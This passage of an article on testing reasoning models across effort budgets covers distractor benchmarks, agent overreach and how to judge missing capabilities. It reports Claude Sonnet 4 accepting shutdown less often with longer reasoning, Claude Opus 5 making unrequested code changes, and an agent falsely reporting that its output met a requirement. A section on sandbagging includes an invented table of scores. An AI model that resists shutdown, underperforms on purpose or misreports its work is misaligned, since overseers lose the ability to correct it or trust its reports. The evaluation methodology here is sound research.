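Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for such declines in nine reasoning models of the time. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The researchers therefore wrote new tasks designed to bring out the problem:

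- Counting with distractors: the model reads that it has an apple and an orange, then an irrelevant probability or piece of computer code, and has to say how many fruits it has. The answer is always two.
- Predicting grades: the model estimates a student's grade from habits such as hours of study and sleep.
- Logic grids: the model combines a long list of clues to work out, for example, where the person who likes salmon is standing.

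They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for more or less reasoning with a token budget and phrases such as "think harder", or with OpenAI's low, medium and high settings. In the natural setup, they left the length to the model, collected five answers to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest.

Only the controlled setup can show that a larger budget causes errors. In the natural setup, a model that gets confused may write more and also answer wrongly, even if the extra length doesn't cause the error.

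Claude Opus 4 did worse with more reasoning in both the controlled and natural setups. With probabilities as distractors, its accuracy on the counting questions fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With code as the distractor, it fell to about 80% in the controlled setup. DeepSeek R1's accuracy declined most, from 70% to 30% with five distractors, but only in the natural setup, so confusion may explain much of the decline. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning when the distractor was code, at least in the controlled setup.

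Claude models often considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, while OpenAI's models resisted distractors better but were misled by familiar puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models recognized the famous birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. Adding irrelevant sentences raised o3's accuracy, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognize. The car-wash question is now famous too, so a model that recognizes it might answer "drive" even when the person only wants a gift card.

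On the grades task, reasoning moved Claude Opus 4 toward a plausible but wrong theory. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, but their correlation with the model's predictions fell from 0.43 without reasoning to 0.22 at the largest budget. Hours of sleep had almost no relation to the real grades, yet their correlation with the predictions rose from 0.30 to 0.57. When the prompt included 16 students with their grades, the predictions followed study hours closely at every budget. Without these examples, the model lacked evidence about the students, and more reasoning could not provide it.

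In their longest answers on the logic grids, the models tended to test one hypothesis after another and second-guess correct deductions. Gema and colleagues also asked the models about being shut down. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned more, the share of its answers accepting shutdown fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. They highlighted this task because its trends were clear, and most of their other safety tasks showed little or no trend. The result is still a reason to run safety tests at several budgets, since a model's answers at low effort may not represent its answers at high effort.

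*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* notes in its limitations section that most of its tasks are synthetic. The model's first inclination is also right on the counting questions, whereas it is usually wrong on the car-wash question. Reasoning on the counting questions is therefore more likely to spoil the answer than improve it. The declines are a reason for caution about very long reasoning, but they don't suggest that low effort is best for questions with a hidden requirement.

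*Lost in the Noise* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that distracting material matters more than length. It used the natural setup on four benchmarks. Without distractors, longer answers were less accurate on two benchmarks and more accurate on the other two. With distractors, longer answers were less accurate on all four, for every model tested. But the natural setup can't establish that length caused the errors, because distractors could make a model both wordier and more often wrong.

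### Agents that do more than the task requires

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared lower and higher effort for four models on tests of AI agents, covering web browsing, programming, science and customer service. Higher effort did not raise accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, benchmark and agent software. The abstract describes higher effort as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", and Sun and colleagues repeat this stronger wording, but the 21 include combinations where accuracy stayed the same.

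If effort made no difference, 21 or more of the 36 comparisons would be equal or lower at least 20% of the time. The result is therefore good evidence against a large, dependable benefit, but weak evidence of harm. It also provides little evidence about very large budgets, because "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens for the three Claude models.

The decline is clearer on FrontierCode, a 2026 coding test from the company Cognition. It has 150 programming tasks and grades both whether a change works and whether it is fit to merge without further editing. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored best at medium effort, with 53.4% on the main set, and that its scores declined above high effort. At the higher settings, the model tended to make unrequested changes, which the grader penalizes even if they improve the code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance*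 describes a problem that the model fixed at low effort by changing one character. At xhigh effort, it also solved the problem but rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

Anthropic found that a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task recovered performance on most of the affected tasks. It gives no figures, and it has an interest in showing that the model isn't at fault, but the explanation fits the example. The extra effort seems to have changed what the model tried to do more than it reduced its ability.

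FrontierCode is easy to confuse with FrontierBench, a different set of 74 command-line tasks. On FrontierBench, Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at xhigh and 43% at max. Anthropic considers the drop from xhigh to max noise, but The Decoder applied the explanation about unrequested changes to it too. Latitude's *Reasoning effort only matters without tests* made the opposite mistake by quoting the FrontierBench scores as FrontierCode's and dismissing the gap as noise.

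Before running its own experiment, Latitude publicly predicted that Opus 5 would do best at a middle effort setting. The model had to fix a bug without running any tests. As effort rose from low to max, it succeeded in 0, 0, 1, 3 and 8 of 13 attempts, so the prediction was wrong for this task. In failed attempts, it usually diagnosed the bug correctly, then rewrote a second file and broke something else. At max effort, it was more likely to add a small fix and leave the second file alone.

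Latitude's prompt told the model to change as little as possible, which may be why more effort led to fewer unnecessary edits instead of more. This explanation would fit Anthropic's finding, but Latitude did not test it and used only one bug. On six tasks where the model could run the tests, it succeeded 18 times out of 18 at every effort level. Running the tests may have made longer reasoning unnecessary, but the tasks may also have been too easy to show a difference.

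Checking helps only if the model checks the right thing. Sun and colleagues found that agents generally verified their work more at higher effort, whether they passed a task at both the lowest and highest levels or failed it at both. On one Terminal-Bench task that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed at low effort, the model reported at its highest effort that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's check rejected it. Each level was run only once, so chance could explain the reversal, but the mistaken report shows how a model can be thorough and still miss an error.

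### Asking for step-by-step reasoning on everyday questions

The closest evidence on questions with a hidden requirement comes from the prompting experiment by Li and colleagues. They added each of three prompts to the CORE-100 questions for four models, making twelve comparisons, all planned in advance. The table gives the change in selectivity with each prompt.

| Model | Think step by step | List the conditions | Break down the goal |
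|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | +0.041 |

Only R1's gain from breaking down the goal remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Asking the models to think step by step made almost no difference, and the 95% intervals rule out a gain of much more than 0.05 for any of the four. GPT-5.4 started at only 0.61, so a lack of room for improvement does not alone explain the result.

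But the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is useless on these questions, because the prompt may have added very little of it before the choice. R1 already reasons before every answer at its default settings. Claude Opus 4.6 may not, but a model that doesn't had to put its choice on the first line, so any steps it wrote came too late to affect the choice. The experiment does show that "think step by step" is not an easy fix for someone using these models at their defaults.

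Listing the conditions seemed to help GPT-5.4 on HOB, as it had helped Llama 4 Scout. The share of questions GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts rose from 65.8% to 74.8%. On CORE-100, the same prompt barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the requirement applied, but it made the model apply absent requirements more often. The two sets differ in format and scoring, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

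### When the model has misread the image

More reasoning is unlikely to fix an answer if the model has misread the evidence. Humanity's First Exam pointed to this problem with easy pictures, and *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) found it with harder ones. GPT-5.5 answered two of 85 visual questions correctly (2.4%) with no reasoning and nine (10.6%) at xhigh effort, which cost nearly a hundred times as much per question. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. People did far better. In the counting tasks, models missed more objects as the true number grew, which suggests that they were not seeing everything in the image.

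More reasoning may even compound a model's misreading of an image. On *CaveBench*, Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% (31 of 200 questions) at low effort to 8.0% (16 of 200) at high effort, while OpenAI's Sol improved with effort. Even if Gemini answered no question correctly at both effort levels, a split this uneven would arise by chance only about 4% of the time, assuming the questions are independent. One possible explanation in the study is that, with more effort, the model attends to more details of the image and then builds on those it has misinterpreted.

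An evaluator can test for this by describing the image in words and asking the question again. If the model now answers correctly at the same effort, it could do the reasoning but had trouble with the image. Giving the model another way to extract information from the image can also help. According to The Decoder, one FrontierBench task required Claude Opus 5 to build a 3D model of a machine part from a drawing it could not view directly. Claude wrote a program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels and completed the task.

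### What the shape of the curve suggests

A score that rises with reasoning effort suggests that low-effort tests understate the model's capability. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests words such as "here" and "you", whose meaning depends on who is speaking and where. GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at xhigh effort, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Someone who tested it only without reasoning would have ranked it below the smaller GPT-5 mini, which scored at least 0.307 at every setting.

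On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on company data, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.6, 49.6, 55.5 and 59.5 as effort rose from low to xhigh, so 59.5 is a lower bound on its capability. But even when more reasoning raises a model's score, a high score may still depend on how the problems are worded. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 gained 20.6 points from no reasoning to low effort on problems about which objects are in front of or behind others. On the longest problems at high effort, it was right 94% of the time on the original versions but only 65% of the time on equivalent rewordings, and none of these responses was cut off.

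The meaning of a flat curve depends on its height. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% at both high and max effort on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), so there was almost nothing left to gain. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 93.6% and 94.6% at four effort levels when identifying the meaning of a word in context. According to the study's subtitle, the labels are the bottleneck, and more reasoning cannot raise a score if the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. A flat curve near the bottom, as in the visual tests, suggests missing information or a missing ability.

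A flat curve at mid-range accuracy may be an average of opposite trends. Suppose that with more reasoning, a model's accuracy rises from 40% to 90% on questions where the car has to be at the car wash, and falls from 90% to 40% on the gift-card versions. If there are equal numbers of each, the average is 65% at both ends, even though accuracy on each type changed by 50 points. Evaluators should plot each type of question separately and check that the token counts rose.

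Peaks need particular care because chance can easily produce them. If five effort levels are equally good, the highest score will fall on one of the three middle levels 60% of the time. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 36% at medium effort, 49% at high and 38% at max on a particle physics task. The apparent peak at high effort could be due to chance, because there were only three runs at each level and the three at medium ranged from 8% to 89%. The results establish only that low effort was much worse, with no run above 11%.

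Choosing the best effort level after seeing the scores also inflates the result. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and reports the level with the best average. This avoids penalizing a model for doing too much at max effort. But if five levels are equally good and each average has a standard error of 2 points, the highest average will overstate the model's true score by about 2.3 points on average. Running the model again at the chosen level and reporting only the new runs would remove this bias.

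If a peak reappears in fresh runs, the next step is to read the answers produced with more reasoning. The model may have made unrequested changes, as on FrontierCode, or second-guessed a correct answer. It may also have become unstable and started to repeat itself, which *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes happening after longer reasoning has initially improved accuracy. Anthropic's *Migration guide* warns that Opus 5 at max effort "can be prone to overthinking" on simpler tasks, so a peak on easy questions may not appear on hard ones.

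If accuracy falls as the reasoning budget grows, the evaluator should first rule out truncation, then remove anything in the question that might distract the model. In the car-wash question, the evaluator can leave out the distance and test every budget again. If accuracy no longer falls, the model's extra reasoning was probably about the distance. If it still falls, the evaluator can add a sentence saying that the car is at home. A model that then succeeds at every budget can use that fact when it is stated, but had been failing to bring it up in its longer reasoning.

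## Deciding whether the capability is missing and reporting the result

If a model fails a question at every reasoning budget, the evaluator still has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or something else about the test kept it from showing. Psychologists face the same problem with infants and animals, which can't explain what they know.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, which is what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which is what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim", but an English speaker who can't follow a Mandarin sentence because they never learned the language lacks the knowledge. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses these examples to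 argue that researchers should make the same distinction when they test machines.

The distinction has led psychologists to design better tests. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated in the air, the babies stared longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

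A fairer test can also strengthen the case that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this may be only because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech. Researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language than their failure to speak, but accepts that Nim might conceivably pass a more accommodating test.

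Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Image-recognition networks of the late 2010s had trouble judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not clearly better than chance after a million. Neither blurred vision nor an unfamiliar set of answers could explain the gap, so the most plausible explanation was a real limitation of those networks.

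Competence is what a system could do under ideal conditions, which makes it harder to test than capability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define it roughly this way for language models in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*. A claim about capability includes the test conditions, so other people can repeat the test.

### Task demands

A task demand is a feature that makes a test harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, turning the sums in an arithmetic test into word problems adds a demand on reading, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder.

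Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each ability with a more demanding method and a less demanding one. For grammar, the more demanding method was to ask the model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and the less demanding one was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to them. The less demanding method generally gave better results, and in three of the four areas tested, the gap was significantly larger for smaller models. A low score is therefore especially weak evidence of a missing ability when the model is small.

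The fourth area used puzzles like the bat-and-ball question, in which a tempting answer is wrong. Here the link with model size was not significant, and the larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer even when Hu and Frank compared it only with the right one. These puzzles most resemble the car-wash question, so a simpler answer format may not help much with that question. Hu and Frank tested only base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions or reason, and did not try prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning.

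Millière and Rathkopf treat a small reasoning budget as another obstacle that can hide competence, and compare it to asking a student to solve a problem without pen and paper. Their clearest example is an experimental model that reasons by repeating internal calculations instead of writing text. It had to fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and needed larger jars because the ____ "were too big". After a few repetitions it favored "jars", and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks".

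The hard part of the car-wash question is noticing that the car has to be there. In a test of whether the model knows how car washes work, noticing this is an extra demand, and it would be better to state the requirement or ask about it directly. But noticing the requirement is part of giving sensible everyday advice, so a test of that ability fails to measure it if the question states the requirement.

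### Twelve models and 1,145 impossible plans

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* argues that models have the necessary knowledge but don't use it. Its evidence comes from SaliTrap, a benchmark of 1,145 requests for help with plans that cannot work. One user wants to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. Another wants to pay at a supermarket with amusement park tokens. The requests contain about six numbers on average, which can lead the model to start calculating. Unlike the car-wash question, these requests offer no right option, so to pass, the model has to point out the problem and decline to carry out the plan.

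Twelve models answered the requests at their default settings. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. Eight models scored below 30%, including MiniMax-M2.7 at 8.8%. All 12 models failed on 207 of the requests.

These scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the researchers kept requests that a model had already failed and rewrote those that were too easy. They used four of the 12 models, including the two with the highest scores, to help select the requests.

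Models often mentioned the problem and carried on anyway. GLM-5.1, for example, did so in 44.0% of its responses. The researchers took such responses from four models and tried each request again in three ways:

- They warned the model that the plan might be impossible and told it to judge this first.
- They told the model that the question was a trap with one impossible premise and asked it to find the premise.
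- They dropped the plan and asked only about the underlying fact, such as whether an open funnel can hold sand.

The last three columns show how often the model then passed. The second column shows what share of all the model's failures the researchers retested, calculated from their published rates.

| Model | Failures retested | After a warning | Told it was a trap | Asked about the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
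| GLM-5.1 | 60% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 56% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 90.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 60.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 89.6% | 90.4% | 91.3% |

More than 90% of these failures disappeared when the researchers revealed that there was a trap or asked about the fact directly. They conclude that the problem is "elicitation, not competence".

### Knowing a fact and using it

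The retest doesn't justify such a broad conclusion. The researchers retested only responses in which the model had already mentioned the problem, so it almost certainly knew the relevant fact. They did not retest the cases in which the model noticed the problem late or not at all, which made up over three quarters of the failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek R1.

The new prompts also helped the model. A model told that a plan contains an impossible premise only has to find it, whereas in the original request it first had to suspect that something was wrong. The question about the bare fact gives away even more. A learner driver may know, when asked, that you check the mirrors before changing lanes, but an examiner is still right to fail a learner who doesn't check them on the road.

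Every request in SaliTrap contains an impossible plan, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score in both the original test and the retests. Adding similar requests with workable plans, such as carrying the sand in a bucket, would identify such a model, as the gift-card question does for the car wash.

The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from another experiment. They gave two models all 1,145 requests with a general instruction to check first whether the tools, materials and conditions were suitable. The rate of outright failures fell from 27.1% to 0.4% for GLM-5.1 and from 43.0% to 5.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Unless the models were objecting to everything, they could evidently spot most of the problems when told to look. But they avoided the trap only 57.4% and 42.5% of the time, respectively, apparently because they often pointed out the problem and then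 helped with the plan anyway. Some of these failures may be less serious than the scores indicate, since the user has at least been warned if the reply mentions that the funnel won't hold sand before calculating the number of trips.

A model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time to produce an example of it. GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then recognized that they didn't rhyme. Newer models would probably do better, but DeepSeek R1, the only one of the seven with reasoning training, failed about as often as the others.

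An evaluator can measure separately whether a model thinks of a fact and whether it can use that fact. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compares a model's performance on a task with and without the necessary facts in the prompt. Suppose a model answers "drive" 10% of the time on the plain car-wash question and 95% of the time when told that the car has to be there. It can use the requirement but rarely thinks of it unprompted. A report that says only that the model "has the knowledge" would omit this failure, which is what matters to a user.

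SaliTrap doesn't show how much a larger reasoning budget would help, because the researchers limited responses to 8,192 tokens and did not compare effort settings. With more reasoning, the models might have caught some of the traps they missed.

### Whether an ability that needs special settings counts

Many researchers would say that a model has a capability if it shows that capability under reasonable conditions, just as a person who needs paper for long division can still do long division. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly calls a capability latent if prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring it out, and absent if the model would need further training. Latent capabilities matter in safety testing because attackers can look for them.

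Critics reply that an ability that appears only under special settings is of little use, and that nobody can refute the claim that a model has an ability if every failure is a reason to try another setting. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that deliberately difficult tests and studies of models' internal workings give strong evidence that language models lack robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. It predates most of the models discussed here, but it is still sensible to apply its standard that a model isn't very good at a task if it succeeds only when the question has a convenient form.

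Part of the disagreement is about words. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes a model's output as the joint product of many internal mechanisms, some sound and some not. A model may therefore have a sound mechanism but answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweighed it. Millière and Rathkopf would say that such a model has the competence but that something interferes with it. For understanding, Queloz and Beckmann also require that the model reliably use the sound mechanism and that this mechanism control the output. So a model that represents the need for the car but answers based on the short distance could be competent by Millière and Rathkopf's definition and still lack understanding by Queloz and Beckmann's.

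The objection about usefulness applies more to some settings than others. A setting is reasonable if a user who doesn't know the answer could choose it in advance and use it for every question of that kind. High effort qualifies if the user can pay for it and is able to wait. A general instruction to check whether a plan can work also qualifies, if it doesn't make the model reject good plans. A reminder that the car has to be at the car wash does not qualify, because only someone who already knows the answer would think of adding it.

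The objection about refutation no longer applies if the evaluator names the largest budget and the permitted prompts in advance and accepts the result.

### When a model holds back

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers often call sandbagging. For example, it could give wrong answers in a safety test because a high score might lead the developer to restrict it. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) argues that a model has a capability, roughly, if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". By that definition, a model that holds back still has the capability.

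An evaluator can distinguish deliberate underperformance from the effect of a small budget by varying the effort setting and the stated consequences of the test separately. The table shows invented scores for two models, with neutral instructions and with a warning that high scores will lead to restrictions.

| Model | Low effort, neutral | High effort, neutral | Low effort, warned | High effort, warned |
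|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by its budget | 40% | 80% | 41% | 79% |
| Holding back | 76% | 82% | 60% | 35% |

The first model's scores rise with effort and don't change with the warning. The second model scores lower after the warning, especially at high effort, perhaps because it can reason more about the consequences. This check can miss a model that deliberately underperforms whenever it detects signs of a test, since it might do so under the neutral instructions too.

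Scores far below chance can be another sign that a model has the capability. On most two-option tests, a model that is right only 10% of the time probably knows something about the right answers, because it avoids them so consistently. But this reasoning doesn't work for hidden-constraint questions, where a strong cue can lead an honest model to the wrong answer nearly every time. A model also has no obvious reason to fail the car-wash question on purpose.

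### A graded rule for conclusions

An evaluator can match the strength of the conclusion to the evidence. Each row in this table also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Failed at this setting | A complete wrong answer, with the setting and token count on record |
| Usually fails at this setting | Repeated runs on many new questions of the same kind, with and without the hidden requirement |
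| Failed at every budget tried | An effort sweep up to a limit named in advance, in which token counts rose, truncation was rare and scores stopped improving |
| Probably lacks the ability | The same failure after reasonable changes to the wording, answer format and instructions, with no sign of holding back |

If the model succeeds under conditions that the evaluator accepted in advance, the evaluator can conclude that the model has the ability under those conditions. The failure at the default setting still belongs in the report.

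The questions have to be similar enough to test one ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines a capability as a consistent pattern across a group of similar test items, not as a score on a named benchmark. For the car-wash question, the group might be errands that require bringing something along. A model could fail all of these and still notice that a shop is closed, so questions about closed shops would belong in a different group.

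The evaluator also has to decide in advance what counts as success and failure. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds, one for problems that a model solves reliably and one for those it practically never solves, with an uncertain region between them. About 60 failures in a row show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 5%. When answers are easy to guess, selectivity is a better measure.

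Testing reworded versions of each problem is useful because average accuracy can hide unstable answers. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, GPT-4.1 averaged 73.1% on the longest problems but solved both versions of a problem only 56.8% of the time. Agreement between versions is not enough to show capability, because a weak model can give the same wrong answer to both.

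### A car-wash case from first failure to verdict

Suppose an evaluator asks Model M the car-wash question without choosing an effort level, and it answers "walk". The log shows that the model ran at medium effort, its default, finished normally and used no reasoning tokens. So far, the evaluator can say only that Model M failed at this setting. In 20 more runs, it answers "walk" 19 times, so the first failure was probably not bad luck, but these runs still test only one question.

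Model M got the question wrong, but the question is too famous to use for further testing. Marina Danilevsky, a scientist at IBM, says "it's been learned". The evaluator therefore writes 100 new scenarios, such as taking a heavy rug to a cleaner across the street. Each has a second version in which the person has nothing to bring, such as going to ask about prices.

Before testing, the evaluator sets two thresholds. Model M will count as having the ability if its selectivity is at least 0.80 at any effort level. If the whole 95% interval for selectivity at max effort is below 0.25, and reasonable changes to the test don't help, the evaluator will conclude that the model probably lacks the ability. The model then answers each version five times under each condition. p_A is how often it chooses to bring the item when the item is needed, and p_R is how often it makes the same choice when the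 item isn't needed.

| Condition | Average reasoning tokens | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Medium effort (default) | 60 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| High effort | 700 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Max effort | 2,600 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| High effort, told to check the plan | 800 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| High effort, requirement stated | 650 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.86 |

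The default setting slightly understated the model's capability, since p_A doubled between medium and high effort. Max effort used almost four times as many tokens as high effort but brought no further gain. No response was cut off, so the evaluator can say that Model M failed at every budget tried.

The instruction to check the plan raises p_A from 0.24 to 0.41 but raises p_R by more, so it only makes the model more cautious. The evaluator also rewords the questions, lets the model answer freely instead of choosing between two options, and tells it that nothing depends on the result. Selectivity at high effort stays between 0.13 and 0.17.

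At max effort the 95% interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.20, entirely below the threshold, so Model M probably lacks the ability to work out for itself that something has to come along. The last row of the table narrows this conclusion, because the model nearly always uses the requirement when the question states it. Someone who looked only at that row might have blamed elicitation, as the SaliTrap researchers did.

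If selectivity had reached 0.85 at high effort, the conclusion would have been that Model M has the ability at high effort but does not show it at its default setting.

### A model reporting statement

The evaluator could report the result like this:

> Between November 20 and 22, 2026, we tested Model M (version 2026-11-03) through its developer's API, with no system prompt or tools and with default sampling settings. We wrote 100 new pairs of everyday questions in English. In one version of each pair the person has to bring something along, and in the other they don't. We asked each version five times at low, medium (default), high and max effort, always in a new conversation. The model used an average of 0, 60, 700 and 2,600 reasoning tokens per response at these levels, and no response reached the output cap of 32,000 tokens. Selectivity was 0.06, 0.08, 0.15 and 0.14, with a margin of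 error of about ±0.06. Rewording the questions, allowing free answers and telling the model to check the plan did not raise it noticeably at high effort. Stating the requirement raised it to 0.86. We conclude that Model M probably lacks the ability to work out unprompted that something has to come along, at budgets up to max effort. We set the threshold for this conclusion before the test. The result covers one kind of hidden requirement and one version of the model. We did not test the model with tools or in its developer's chat app, where the settings may differ.

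An abstract needs to state the result in one sentence that keeps the main conditions. For this test, the sentence could be "Even at max effort, Model M (November 2026) usually failed to notice that an errand required bringing something along, although it took the requirement into account when told about it."
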